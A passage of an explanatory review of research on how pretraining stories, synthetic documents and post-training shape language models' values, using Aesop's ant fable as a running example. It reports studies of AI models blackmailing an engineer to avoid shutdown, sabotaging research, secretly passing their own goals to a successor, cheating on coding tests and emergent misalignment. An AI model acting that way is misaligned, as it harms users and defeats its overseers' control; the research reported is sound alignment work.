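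The experiment would also need copies of the model trained on only the fables, only the advice, or neither. If the mean fables alone made a model less willing to share, they would have taught meanness directly, as the pro-American documents often taught patriotism without the cheese training. The frugal advice would have taught meanness only if it reduced sharing more in the model trained on the mean fables than in the model trained on no fables.

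Each set of fables should come in two versions. In one, the narrator says that thrift goes with meanness (or with kindness), and in the other, the reader has to infer it. Given Hahm and colleagues' results, the explicit version is likely to have an effect. The implicit version is closer to most real stories, and nobody seems to have tested it.

The affinity effect from *Story Imprinting* probably gives prudence an initial advantage in a finished chatbot. A base model introduced as a miser might lean towards meanness instead.

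The Charter experiment suggests a simple way for a developer to teach thrift without meanness, whatever the model has read. The developer could include, among the frugal examples, a few in which someone with plenty to spare asks whether to help a neighbour and the Assistant recommends sharing. Only these examples would distinguish prudence from meanness, so even 2% might be enough. But if every neighbour in the examples receives food, the model could learn to always recommend giving food away, as Gemini learned to ask for clarification about 1+1. The developer would also need examples in which the user has little food and the Assistant advises keeping it.

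## Stories of villainous and helpful AI: which portrayal a model follows

The Terminator's two roles are one example of a much larger contradiction in how models' training data portrays machines. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of the crew, while R2-D2 in *Star Wars* repeatedly rescues his friends. Essays and research papers describe many more machines that lie, seek power or resist being switched off. Researchers have studied this contradiction more closely than any other in narrative text, partly because the models trained on these portrayals are AI systems themselves.

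An AI is misaligned if it works against its developers and users, for example by deceiving them. Some researchers worry about self-fulfilling misalignment, in which a model that takes itself to be an AI may expect to turn on people because most of the AI systems in its training text do. Stories about AI might affect the Assistant more directly than animal fables do, since a model is unlikely to take itself for an animal. The difference may be small, though. In preliminary experiments in *Story Imprinting*, traits transferred about as well from human characters as from AI ones.

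### Adding good or bad machines to the training text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model read ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents that discuss AI, using a list of terms that caught about 9% of the pretraining documents. Other models read ordinary web text plus one of two sets of synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, and always behaves well in one set and badly in the other. These documents include news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

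The main test has 2,671 two-option questions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own. The table shows the percentage of the time that models chose the misaligned option when the prompt told them they were an AI. "Throughout" means that the added documents made up about 1% of the text at every stage before post-training. "At the end" means that they made up half of a final billion tokens, so these models saw about a tenth as many added documents as the "Throughout" models.

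| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Bad AI added throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Bad AI added at the end | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Good AI added throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Good AI added at the end | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Good AI added throughout, most other AI text removed | 4.2 | 10.6 |

The good portrayal had a large effect, most of which remained after post-training. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rate was 9% for the model that had read about good AI throughout and 34% for the one that had read only ordinary web text. Removing the rest of the AI text made little further difference, so a model can read a lot about bad AI and still follow the good portrayal.

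The documents closely matched the test, which helps explain how 1% of the text could have this effect. Each question had about 2,800 good documents written about similar scenarios, far more than ordinary web text is likely to contain. In terms of the mixture formula, the question is a strong cue for those documents. But the models had not just memorised answers. On 1,503 questions for which the researchers wrote no documents, the good portrayal still lowered the misaligned rate from 40% to 6% before post-training.

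The evidence that bad portrayals do harm is less clear. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned option half the time, and so would one that always chose the first option, because the researchers averaged over both orders. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest bias towards one position, so its score of 44.7% may partly reflect confusion. The rise to 50.8% with bad portrayals therefore doesn't show that the model learned to imitate them. On the questions without matching documents, the same portrayals had no effect. But a model that had just been trained on half a billion tokens about bad AI clearly did follow the portrayals, since confusion can't explain its score of 73.5%.

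Tice and colleagues didn't train any model on known amounts of both portrayals, so their study can't show whether a model's behavior would match how often each portrayal appears. They also trained each model only once and didn't use reinforcement learning in post-training. When they fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the misalignment rates stayed roughly the same.

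### Novels about a loyal machine

Most of the documents in that experiment read like short articles, but Tice and colleagues also tried long fiction. Some of it came from Hyperstition AI, a project that generates stories about well-behaved machines. Aaron's *Silicon Morality Plays* describes the project's first collection, 5,000 AI-written novels based on plots in the public domain. One retells *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion who stays helpful to the end.

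A second collection had about 29,000 stories in which an invented kind of being treats people well. The being's name was a new token, so the model had no earlier associations with it. At test time, the prompt told the model that it was one of these beings.

When the researchers added either collection of stories during midtraining, the models chose the misaligned option much more often than a model given the article-like documents. The model that identified as the invented being still chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary web text. But the researchers had removed most text about AI from the training data of all the story models, which alone had lowered the rate by 14 percentage points, so the stories may not have contributed to the improvement.

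Most of a long story is about scenery, plot and other people, and the AI often isn't the main character. The article-like documents also resembled the test, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fiction. Still, the project's leader has become a little more pessimistic about fiction as an efficient way to give an AI a character, and wants to try stories as simple and repetitive as television for toddlers.

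Fables are much shorter than *Huckleberry Finn*, and nearly every sentence bears on the moral. The objection that stories waste words is therefore weaker for "The Ant and the Grasshopper" than for a novel about a kind ant.

### Stories, documents and reasons at Anthropic

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with fiction. The researchers were trying to reduce agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful to reach its goal. In Anthropic's best-known test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models then blackmail him.

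The researchers think this happened because the safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They think that in an unfamiliar, dramatic scene, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how such stories go. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. The name seems to have acted as a cue for which portrayal to follow, though the model also misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

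Kutasov and colleagues first tested stories alone. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They then trained it on a generic set of chats. It misbehaved less often than a model trained only on the chats, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar temptations.

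In a larger experiment, the researchers combined stories with documents that discuss the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. To estimate how much the stories contributed, the researchers compared models trained on documents with and without about 12,000 stories. The stories reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the comparison.

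These stories narrate an AI's thoughts as it sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this psychological content matters, but they accept that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might work. Comparing these stories with others of the same length about unkind AI, or about no AI at all, would help settle the question.

A separate experiment used chat examples instead of stories or documents. The researchers collected about 10,000 cases in which an assistant had a chance to do wrong and didn't take it. Training a model on them lowered its average misbehaviour rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%. They then generated new replies with an extra instruction, such as one to think carefully about the role of AI in the world, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant still did the right thing in every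 example, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its decision. Training on the best version of this data lowered the rate to about 3%.

Reasons also helped when the examples were much less like the test and showed an assistant advising a user on an ethical dilemma. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test. But discussing a dilemma achieved little unless the advice was well written. When the researchers skipped the last step, in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

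If this carries over to fables, a model would learn more from an ant that explains why it shares its grain than from one that simply shares it, and might learn still more from L'Estrange's commentaries. But the evidence comes from an assistant's own replies, and a story's narrator may not have the same effect.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the constitution documents persists through reinforcement learning. They trained several versions of a small Claude model on tasks that reward harmless behaviour. The versions already trained on the documents were ahead of the others at the start and remained ahead throughout.

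### OpenAI's negative result

Two months earlier, in March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a much less encouraging result. The researchers started with three copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the documents about good AI from *Alignment Pretraining*, trained another on the same amount about bad AI, and gave the third neither. All three then went through reasoning post-training, which included reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't hide the effect of the documents.

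On the two-option questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the good-AI copy scored best and the bad-AI copy worst, as expected. But the gaps between copies were smaller than in the original study, and all three copies scored much higher. The gaps were even smaller on the questions without matching documents.

The other tests were more realistic. Some were chats, including conversations selected from ChatGPT traffic because they tend to draw out deception. The good-AI and bad-AI copies scored about the same on most of these, but the good-AI copy did better on a blackmail scenario and the bad-AI copy did better on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In the remaining tests, the models acted as agents, for instance on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. Results varied from test to test, but the three copies' average scores were indistinguishable. Further reinforcement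 learning changed the scores on these realistic tests more than the choice of documents did.

OpenAI also found that models trained on either kind of document were at least as well aligned as the third copy on every chat test. Documents about bad AI sometimes helped more than documents about good AI. The researchers have no firm explanation, but suggest that any discussion of alignment may make the subject more prominent for the model, so that later training teaches good behaviour faster.

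The same thing may have happened in *Alignment Pretraining*, where the model trained on text about bad AI throughout ended up safer after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text (26.8% against 41.0%). The mixture formula suggests how this could work. Suppose a good AI takes the good option 90% of the time, a vaguely imagined bad one 40% and a vividly described bad one 5%. A training example of a good choice then favours the good AI over the vague villain by 2.25 to one and over the vivid villain by 18 to one, so the vivid villain would be easier to rule out. But this doesn't explain why adding text about bad AI at the end left a model worse off after the same post-training. Each condition had only one training run, so part of the pattern could be chance.

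### Why the results differ

The three groups used methods that differed in almost every part. The table lists the main differences. In it, "Geodesic" means Geodesic Research, the organisation behind *Alignment Pretraining*.

| | Geodesic | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini | Claude Haiku and Sonnet models |
| Reading | An AI makes a good or bad choice | The same kind of documents | Constitution documents and stories |
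| Later training | Chats and pairs of better and worse answers | Examples, then reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | Chats, then reinforcement learning on harmlessness |
| Main tests | Two-option dilemmas | The same dilemmas, chats and agent tasks | Blackmail and similar temptations |
| Effect of good portrayals at the end | Large | Small on the dilemmas, none on average for agents | Large |

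The later training is probably the most important difference. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded the kind of behaviour that the documents described, so it could strengthen their effect. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to reasoning problems, which a good AI and a bad one could both give, so it was a harder test of whether an effect survives reinforcement learning. Similarly, in Baines and colleagues' experiment with an AI clerk, the documents mattered much less after reinforcement learning on assignments that fitted both motives.

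The content of the documents could also matter. OpenAI's documents show an AI in one dilemma at a time, while Anthropic's describe a whole character and the principles behind it. When Baines and colleagues replaced examples of clerks applying two of the Charter's rules with general descriptions of the same rules, their documents had less effect. But OpenAI's documents consisted largely of examples, so the lack of a general account is a more likely explanation than a shortage of examples.

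The amount of training text probably isn't the cause. OpenAI mentions that 340 million tokens may be too few, but Anthropic saw large effects with about that many, and *Alignment Pretraining* found that only 500 million were enough at the end of training.

OpenAI used tests further from the training documents, which may explain why its results differ from those of *Alignment Pretraining*. But this isn't enough to explain the difference from Anthropic's results, because Anthropic's stories made blackmail rarer even though they weren't about blackmail. The two labs' results also partly agree, since blackmail was the one chat test on which OpenAI's good-AI copy clearly beat the bad-AI copy.

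OpenAI's models also reasoned before answering and did well on the dilemmas whichever documents they were trained on, so the documents had less room to improve their scores. A researcher could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on each lab's documents, then on either reasoning tasks or harmlessness tasks, and giving every copy the same tests. If the constitution documents still reduced blackmail after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, the documents' content would explain more of the disagreement than the later training does.

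For now, OpenAI's result is a reason to doubt that stories alone can determine how a heavily trained model behaves. A preference for thrift learned from fables might fade in the same way during months of training on code, or it might survive because code has nothing to do with thrift. We can't tell which from OpenAI's experiment, because cheating on a coding task is itself an alignment issue.

### Comments inserted from the start

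OpenAI added all of its extra text after pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether it matters when a model is first exposed to the values it is supposed to adopt. They took about 10% of their pretraining documents, with harmful and harmless documents each making up half of the tokens. At a random point in each document, they inserted a short first-person comment that judged the preceding text by the standards of a written constitution. They put a special assistant marker before each comment so that the model could learn the comments as a distinct voice. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text.

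This is closer to L'Estrange's Aesop than to the stories of good AI, because the text still contains the bad example but adds someone's opinion of it.

The researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model's training data included the comments throughout pretraining, while another's included the same comments only during midtraining. All the models then had the same post-training. The model trained on the comments early followed the constitution more closely. In moral dilemmas that the training had not covered, it also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the model trained on them late. It ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the late model and the models trained without the comments ranked learning and creativity highest.

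Early comments weren't better at everything. Midtraining was enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its rules. In *Alignment Pretraining*, documents added at the end worked almost as well as documents added throughout, perhaps because they closely resembled the test. Early exposure may matter more when a model has to apply a value in an unfamiliar setting. In moral dilemmas, early comments gave a smaller model trained on less text an advantage of only about four points, so experiments on small models could miss the effect.

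The values learned in pretraining did not carry over automatically to the Assistant. In the dilemmas, the early comments lost most of their benefit when the post-training chats contained ordinary answers instead of reflections in the same style. Minder and colleagues call the link between the learned values and the Assistant "persona binding." A base model might similarly learn L'Estrange's opinion of the ant but never apply it as a chatbot, because nothing in its post-training sounds like L'Estrange.

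When the researchers rewrote the comments in the third person for a smaller model, it also followed the constitution little better than a model with no comments. Most fables and their morals are in the third person, so they may be a weak way to teach a chatbot its own values. However, *Story Imprinting* found that models picked up habits from characters described in the third person, although it trained them on the stories much later and much more intensively.

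Minder and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All the models became less aligned, but those trained on the comments early stayed more aligned than the others. The researchers didn't test whether the effect persists after reinforcement learning, so their work doesn't settle the dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The villains behind emergent misalignment

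A model that follows the helpful portrayal by default may still have learned the villainous one. Evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful material, such as insecure code or subtly dangerous medical advice, makes it behave badly in unrelated areas.

One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to represent malicious characters, and the fine-tuning brings them out. To find where those characters come from, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on harmful medical, legal or security advice (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). The models then gave misaligned answers to general questions 17% to 35% of the time. Models fine-tuned on harmless advice about the same subjects almost never did.

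The researchers broke the models' activations into features and looked for those that training on the harmful advice had strengthened. Many involved sarcasm, manipulation, role-play or attempts to make an assistant drop its rules. Features linked to refusing requests and to being an assistant became weaker. When the researchers strengthened a single "harmful persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, without harmful fine-tuning, 62% of its answers were misaligned. Suppressing features of this kind in the harmful models lowered the rate to about 1% in some cases.

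Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web documents for those that activated these features most strongly. They found fictional villains, character descriptions from fan sites, texts about domination and control, and sarcastic opinion pieces on many subjects. The models' developers haven't published their training data, so the researchers searched an open collection that is probably similar. A document that activates a feature also didn't necessarily help to create it. The results suggest that much of the text behind the villainous persona isn't about AI, so removing stories like HAL's would still leave many human villains for a model to learn from.

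If the models learned to portray villains from such texts, training on more of them might directly cause emergent misalignment. The researchers selected 1,000 relevant documents for each of three features, paired each document with a suitable user request, and fine-tuned models to reply with that document. The models often became incoherent, but they gave misaligned answers less than 5% of the time.

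In another version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new request and reply. Training on these produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, and most of the models' other answers still made sense. When the replies were inspired by random documents, the same model gave misaligned answers only 4% of the time, so the subject of the documents mattered. But a relevant subject wasn't enough without the right form, and Vetter and colleagues can't yet say whether what mattered was the style of a chatbot's answer or something else about text written by a model.

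One possible reading is that fine-tuning connects a villain the model has already learned to the role of the Assistant, rather than teaching it a new one, and that text resembling a chatbot's reply makes this connection more easily than a page from a fan site. This would be persona binding with a bad character. It would also fit *Story Imprinting*, whose stories were all written by a model. Fine-tuning a chatbot on L'Estrange's own text might have much less effect than fine-tuning it on a model's retelling of the same fables. However, the experiment shows little about pretraining, where a model is trained on vastly more human writing and has no Assistant role.

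Training on text about good AI did not prevent emergent misalignment in *Alignment Pretraining*. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of their models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on text about good AI throughout, and no kind of pretraining was consistently safer than the others.

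The mixture formula makes this less surprising. Suppose that the stories of good AI reduce the villain's weight from 10% to 1%, and that each piece of harmful advice is three times as likely to come from the villain as from the good AI. The villain's odds start at 1 to 9 without the stories and 1 to 99 with them, an elevenfold reduction. Three harmful examples multiply the odds by 27, which is more than enough to reverse that reduction, and Vetter and colleagues trained on 5,400 examples. The stories would protect the model only if they reduced the villain's weight to almost zero or changed what the villain does.

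The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot that has learned generosity from thousands of stories in which an ant shares its grain with a grasshopper. If it has also learned the version in which the ant refuses and tells the grasshopper to dance, a short course of fine-tuning on cold-hearted replies could make it respond like that ant instead.

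## Fine-tuning toward one side of a value disagreement

A chatbot fine-tuned to answer like the ant that refuses to share may still be able to argue for generosity. A user could test this by asking it to argue for sharing. If it makes a good case, it has kept both lessons and changed only its default, which is how a model answers when the prompt names no perspective. If it keeps recommending thrift, it has also lost steerability, which is how faithfully a model adopts a perspective when told to.

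In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured both while training models toward one side of a disagreement. They used multiple-choice questions rather than stories, but the questions presented conflicts between values that reasonable people hold, and they controlled which value the training favoured.

### Training toward one pole

The questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday decisions that GPT-4 wrote and research students checked. Each has two answers, which represent opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions from the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. These include individualism against collectivism, indulgence against restraint, and long-term against short-term orientation, where thrift counts as a long-term value. No dimension sets thrift directly against generosity, since feeding a neighbour is closer to collectivism,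 or to the care side of the dimension that contrasts care with achievement.

For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, or twelve copies in all. They repeated this with three methods:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to reproduce the chosen answer. They used it on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** trains a separate reward model to score answers by how well they fit a set of preferences, then trains the language model to earn high scores. They used it on Llama-3.1.
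- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. They used it on GPT-4.1 mini.

They kept every question about work and family out of the training, along with a third of the questions on each other topic.

The researchers measured the model's default by asking the held-out questions with no perspective named. They measured steerability by describing one pole as a principle and telling the model to follow it without exception. A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the matching answer for both poles. A model that always gave the answer it was trained on would score zero, as would a model that gave the same moral for both versions of the ant fable.

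### How quickly one side took over

Under supervised fine-tuning, all three models chose the trained side on nearly every held-out question well before finishing one pass through the training questions. The table shows results for Llama-3.1, averaged over its twelve copies. In the second and third rows, the model answered in its own words, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 7. A 4 is balanced, and a 7 is fully on the trained side (second row) or the requested side (third row).

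| Test | Before training | 48 updates | 1,314 updates | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerable questions, multiple choice | 88% | 27% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Own words, no instruction | 4.00 | 5.54 | 6.11 | 6.09 |
| Own words, told to take the untrained side | 6.28 | 5.94 | 4.89 | 5.12 |

Forty-eight updates is about a tenth of one pass through the training questions. By the end, Llama chose the trained side on 99% each of the questions about work and the questions about family, though it had trained on neither topic. Only about 1% of those questions were still steerable. The training therefore changed how the model treated the value itself, at least for questions of this kind.

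The last row is much less alarming than the first. Models that almost never picked the other side's answer from a list could still lean toward that side when they wrote their own answers. A developer who tested the ant's dilemma only with options A and B might conclude that a chatbot could no longer argue for sharing, when it could still do so in a paragraph, though less strongly than before.

Giving a model a one-sided default also doesn't have to make it much less steerable. With DPO, GPT-4.1 mini's default became almost completely one-sided at every training strength the researchers tried. More than 80% of the questions stayed steerable at the weakest strength, but fewer than 25% did at the strongest.

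### Failing to recognise the other view

A model that doesn't follow an instruction to argue for sharing may be unable to identify which answer favors sharing, or it may identify that answer but not give it. To distinguish these cases, Dierking and colleagues described a pole and asked the model which of the two answers matched it, specifying that the question was not about its own preference. As with steering, the model had to answer correctly for both poles.

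Llama's recognition of the right answer fell from 76% to 11% during supervised fine-tuning. On most of the questions where steering failed to produce the right answer, the model also failed to recognise it.

The researchers then fine-tuned the fully trained copies only on recognition questions. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the copies still chose their trained side by default 90% of the time. One exception, relevant to the ant, was the copy trained toward short-term thinking, which chose the short-term answer on only 35% of questions afterwards. The original Llama had favoured the long-term side, so the extra training seems to have restored that preference.

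This repair is easy to apply, but the diagnosis behind it is less certain. The recognition test uses the same kind of answer pair as the training questions, and hundreds of updates had taught the model to pick one side of such pairs. If it did so regardless of the rest of the prompt, it would fail both the recognition and steering tests even if it still understood both sides. The answers it wrote in its own words suggest it did understand them, at least in part. Dierking and colleagues also point out that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so training on one could directly improve performance on the other.

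They repeated the experiment on opinion-survey questions, with the majority views of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans as the poles, and the results weaken the link further. Before training, the model could follow both sides on 46% of the held-out questions but recognised both on only 13%. Afterwards it followed both on 31% and recognised both on 33%. Steerability fell while recognition rose, which shouldn't happen if failed recognition is the main reason steering fails. Recognition training still helped, raising both figures to about 65%.

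### How a small reward advantage becomes a rule

RLHF and DPO both aim to earn reward without moving too far from the original model. If the training runs to completion, and nothing limits what the model can learn, the result follows a simple formula:

P_new(answer | prompt) ∝ P_base(answer | prompt) × exp(β × reward)

The symbol ∝ means that the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The number β sets how weakly the training penalises departures from the original model, so a larger β means more pressure. When there are two possible answers, only the difference between their rewards matters:

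new odds = old odds × exp(β × reward advantage)

Suppose a model recommends thrift 70% of the time and generosity 30%, and the reward for generosity is 0.2 higher. The odds of generosity start at 3 to 7, or 0.43, and fine-tuning multiplies them by exp(0.2β). With β at 1, the multiplier is 1.22, which raises the odds to 0.52 and the probability to about 34%. With the same reward difference, generosity reaches 76% when β is 10 (a multiplier of 7.4) and 99.99% when β is 50 (a multiplier of about 22,000).

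An advantage of that size is realistic. When Dierking and colleagues trained reward models on unanimous preferences, the median gap between the two answers ranged from 0.08 to 0.50, depending on the dimension and the pole.

The formula also shows that a model's default can change long before its steerability does. Suppose the original model recommends generosity only 1% of the time when the prompt asks for thrifty advice, and that generosity earns the same extra reward with that prompt.

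| β | Generosity, neutral prompt | Generosity, prompt asks for thrift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 34% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 76% | 7% |
| 20 | 96% | 36% |
| 50 | 99.99% | 99.6% |

At a β of 10, this model recommends generosity by default and thrift when the user asks for it. At 50, it recommends generosity whatever the user asks for. The DPO results roughly follow this pattern. But the example assumes that the model is rewarded for generosity even when the user asks for thrift, and Dierking and colleagues never trained on prompts that asked for the opposite of the preferred value. Their models extended the preference to those prompts without being rewarded for it.

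In the RLHF runs, Llama chose the trained side by default on 57% of questions when β was 10, and on more than 90% at most settings from 50 upward. When β was low, the model often stayed on the side it originally favoured. This is consistent with the formula, since with a β of 10 and an advantage of 0.2, the rewarded answer becomes more likely than the other only if its probability started above about 12%.

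The formula is less accurate for steerability when the models answered in their own words. The copies with the weakest pressure were the least steerable, scoring 4.3 on the seven-point scale when β was 10, compared with 5.4 when it was 1,000. Real training stops early and changes a model in ways the formula leaves out.

Reward training can also nearly erase a minority view. To simulate disagreement among raters, the researchers reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions. The reward models still scored the majority's side higher on most questions, usually by a wide margin. At the highest pressure, the language model then took that side on 93% of questions, compared with 92% when the preferences were unanimous. When the researchers reversed 45% of the preferences, it took the majority's side on 70%. A model that matched the frequencies of the preferences would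 have done so on about 75% and 55% of questions, respectively. If three-quarters of raters preferred advice to share and the rest preferred advice to save, the model could end up almost never advising people to save.

### Why common preference data change less

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning and then preference training. At intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o judged whether each reply's stance on the topic was supportive, opposed or neutral.

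Supervised fine-tuning set the models' stances early in the training. The researchers compared two popular datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, and Alpaca, which contains synthetic instructions and answers. Neither is meant to teach opinions. Training the smallest Llama on WildChat raised its probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 38 points, and the probability came close to its peak in the first 9% of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca instead raised its support for immigration by 15 points. These shifts match the datasets, since 72% of the WildChat examples related to the test topics were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

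The researchers then trained the models on UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two common sets of paired answers. They used DPO, a variant called SimPO, and PPO, a standard algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step of RLHF. They report that stances hardly moved. This is true of most of their results, but in one comparison SimPO raised support on climate change by 27 points.

The preferred and rejected answers in these datasets usually take similar stances and differ in length, tone or style. To test whether this explained the result, Bhatia and colleagues had a model write a supporting and an opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models to prefer the supporting replies and others to prefer the opposing ones. With these pairs, DPO raised the small Llama's support for immigration by 53 points when it was trained to prefer supporting replies. When it was trained to prefer opposing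 replies, it moved only part of the way toward opposition, a stance it had rarely taken after supervised fine-tuning.

The two studies mostly agree once we account for how one-sided their data were. In Dierking and colleagues' unanimous condition, the two answers to a question always expressed opposite values, and the preferred answer always expressed the same one. In UltraFeedback, neither value is consistently preferred. The reward advantage of one value over the other is therefore close to zero, so exp(β × advantage) in the formula is close to 1 and the odds barely change. Even with an advantage of 0.01 and a β of 10, generosity would rise only from 30% to 32%.

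One-sided data are not enough by themselves to change a model's stance. PPO hardly changed the stance on immigration even with the opposing replies, probably because Bhatia and colleagues heavily penalised departures from the starting model. When they weakened the penalty, stances moved more. The size of the change depends on the reward advantage multiplied by β, so the stance may hardly move if either is too small.

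Supervised fine-tuning has no such penalty, and it changed the models quickly in both studies. A developer could therefore accidentally train a model to take one side of the ant's dilemma, using examples meant only to teach it to follow instructions, and later preference training might not reverse this. Bhatia and colleagues tested only the models' default responses, so the models may still have been able to argue for the other side when asked.

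### Fiction at four stages of training

Post-training could also affect which stories a model tells, and so which lessons its fiction can carry. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the open model OLMo 32B: the base model, and the same model after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO, and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version continued human-written stories from a point 40% to 90% of the way through. The stories came from *The New Yorker*, writing workshops and a free self-publishing site.

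A classifier labelled the main emotion of every sentence. The table gives approximate percentages for the *New Yorker* stories.

| Sentences expressing | Human endings | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20 | 47 | 7.5 |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21 | 33 | 13 |
| No marked emotion | 29 | 13 | 45 |

The base model wrote far more conflict than the human authors, and the final model wrote far less. Sadness and warmth stayed comparatively stable after supervised fine-tuning. The stories also moved between subjects in more even steps, with unevenness falling from 8% below the human level in the base model to 22% below in the final model.

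Variety between stories shrank too. The base model's style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did, while the final model's varied about half as much as the human authors'. The final model also adapted less to the text it was continuing. The share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by up to 18 percentage points between the three sources in the human endings, but by only 3 in the model's.

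Some of the difference between the base model and the later ones may come from the prompt, because the base model received only the story while the others were also told to continue it. Conflict and surprise also dropped in three other model families, but not as far below the human level. Their finished versions scored between 33% and 39% on the *New Yorker* stories, compared with 41% for humans and about 20% for OLMo.

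Li and colleagues measured the texture of the stories, not their morals. A calm story can still end with the ant refusing, but that refusal is the fable's main conflict, so a model that avoids conflict may be more likely to have the ant relent. A researcher could check this by having all four versions finish the fable from the moment the grasshopper begs, then counting how often the ant refuses.

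### Speaking for a described person

The models in Dierking and colleagues' study learned one value at a time, whereas commercial post-training combines many aims. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested whether post-training had made Gemma, Qwen and Llama models less steerable. Many of their tests give a model several answers from one person and ask it to predict that person's next answer. The post-trained models were significantly less accurate than the base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, they usually matched or beat the base models.

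The damage was mostly to the models' calibration. On questions from the World Values Survey, the finished Gemma model was much too confident in its guesses. It picked the person's actual answer 40.4% of the time, barely below the base model's 42.1%. But the average loss, a penalty for giving the actual answer a low probability, rose from 1.50 to 4.10, which corresponds to the typical probability falling from about 22% to 2%.

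Zhou, Liu and colleagues (September 2026) found that training changes models' responses to personas unevenly. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, they measured how much a model's answer changes when one detail of a described person changes, such as age or tolerance for risk. They compared seven open base models with their trained versions. Overall, these effects were between 0.76 and 4.96 times as large after training, so some models responded far more strongly to a persona. The change also varied within a model, as in OLMo-3, where supervised fine-tuning strengthened most effects but weakened those of gender.

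In one experiment, the prompt gave both a country (the United States or India) and a preference, such as a liking for careful planning, which was only sometimes relevant to the question. Zhou and colleagues compared how strongly the country affected the answer when the preference was relevant and when it was not. Training lowered the country's relative influence in Tülu, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 and raised it in Qwen3.5, with no clear change in OLMo-3 or Llama-3.1. The experiment used only 24 questions, but the results are enough to rule out the idea that post-training always makes models rely more, or always less, on one kind of cue.

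For the ant fable, a prompt might describe a user who comes from a close-knit village and likes to plan ahead. Training might make one model's advice depend more on the village and another's more on the planning. This fits the earlier finding that post-training strengthened the representation of different moral values in different model families.

A model can respond more strongly to personas and still be less steerable, because its responses can be wrong. In six of eight comparisons with American survey data, the version that responded more to personas matched real people's answers less well. A single adjustment to each model's confidence removed nearly all of that gap, which agrees with Sorensen and colleagues' results. The adjustment could not correct the direction of the differences between groups, which the models got right only 57% to 70% of the time.

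### Keeping both sides, and what it costs

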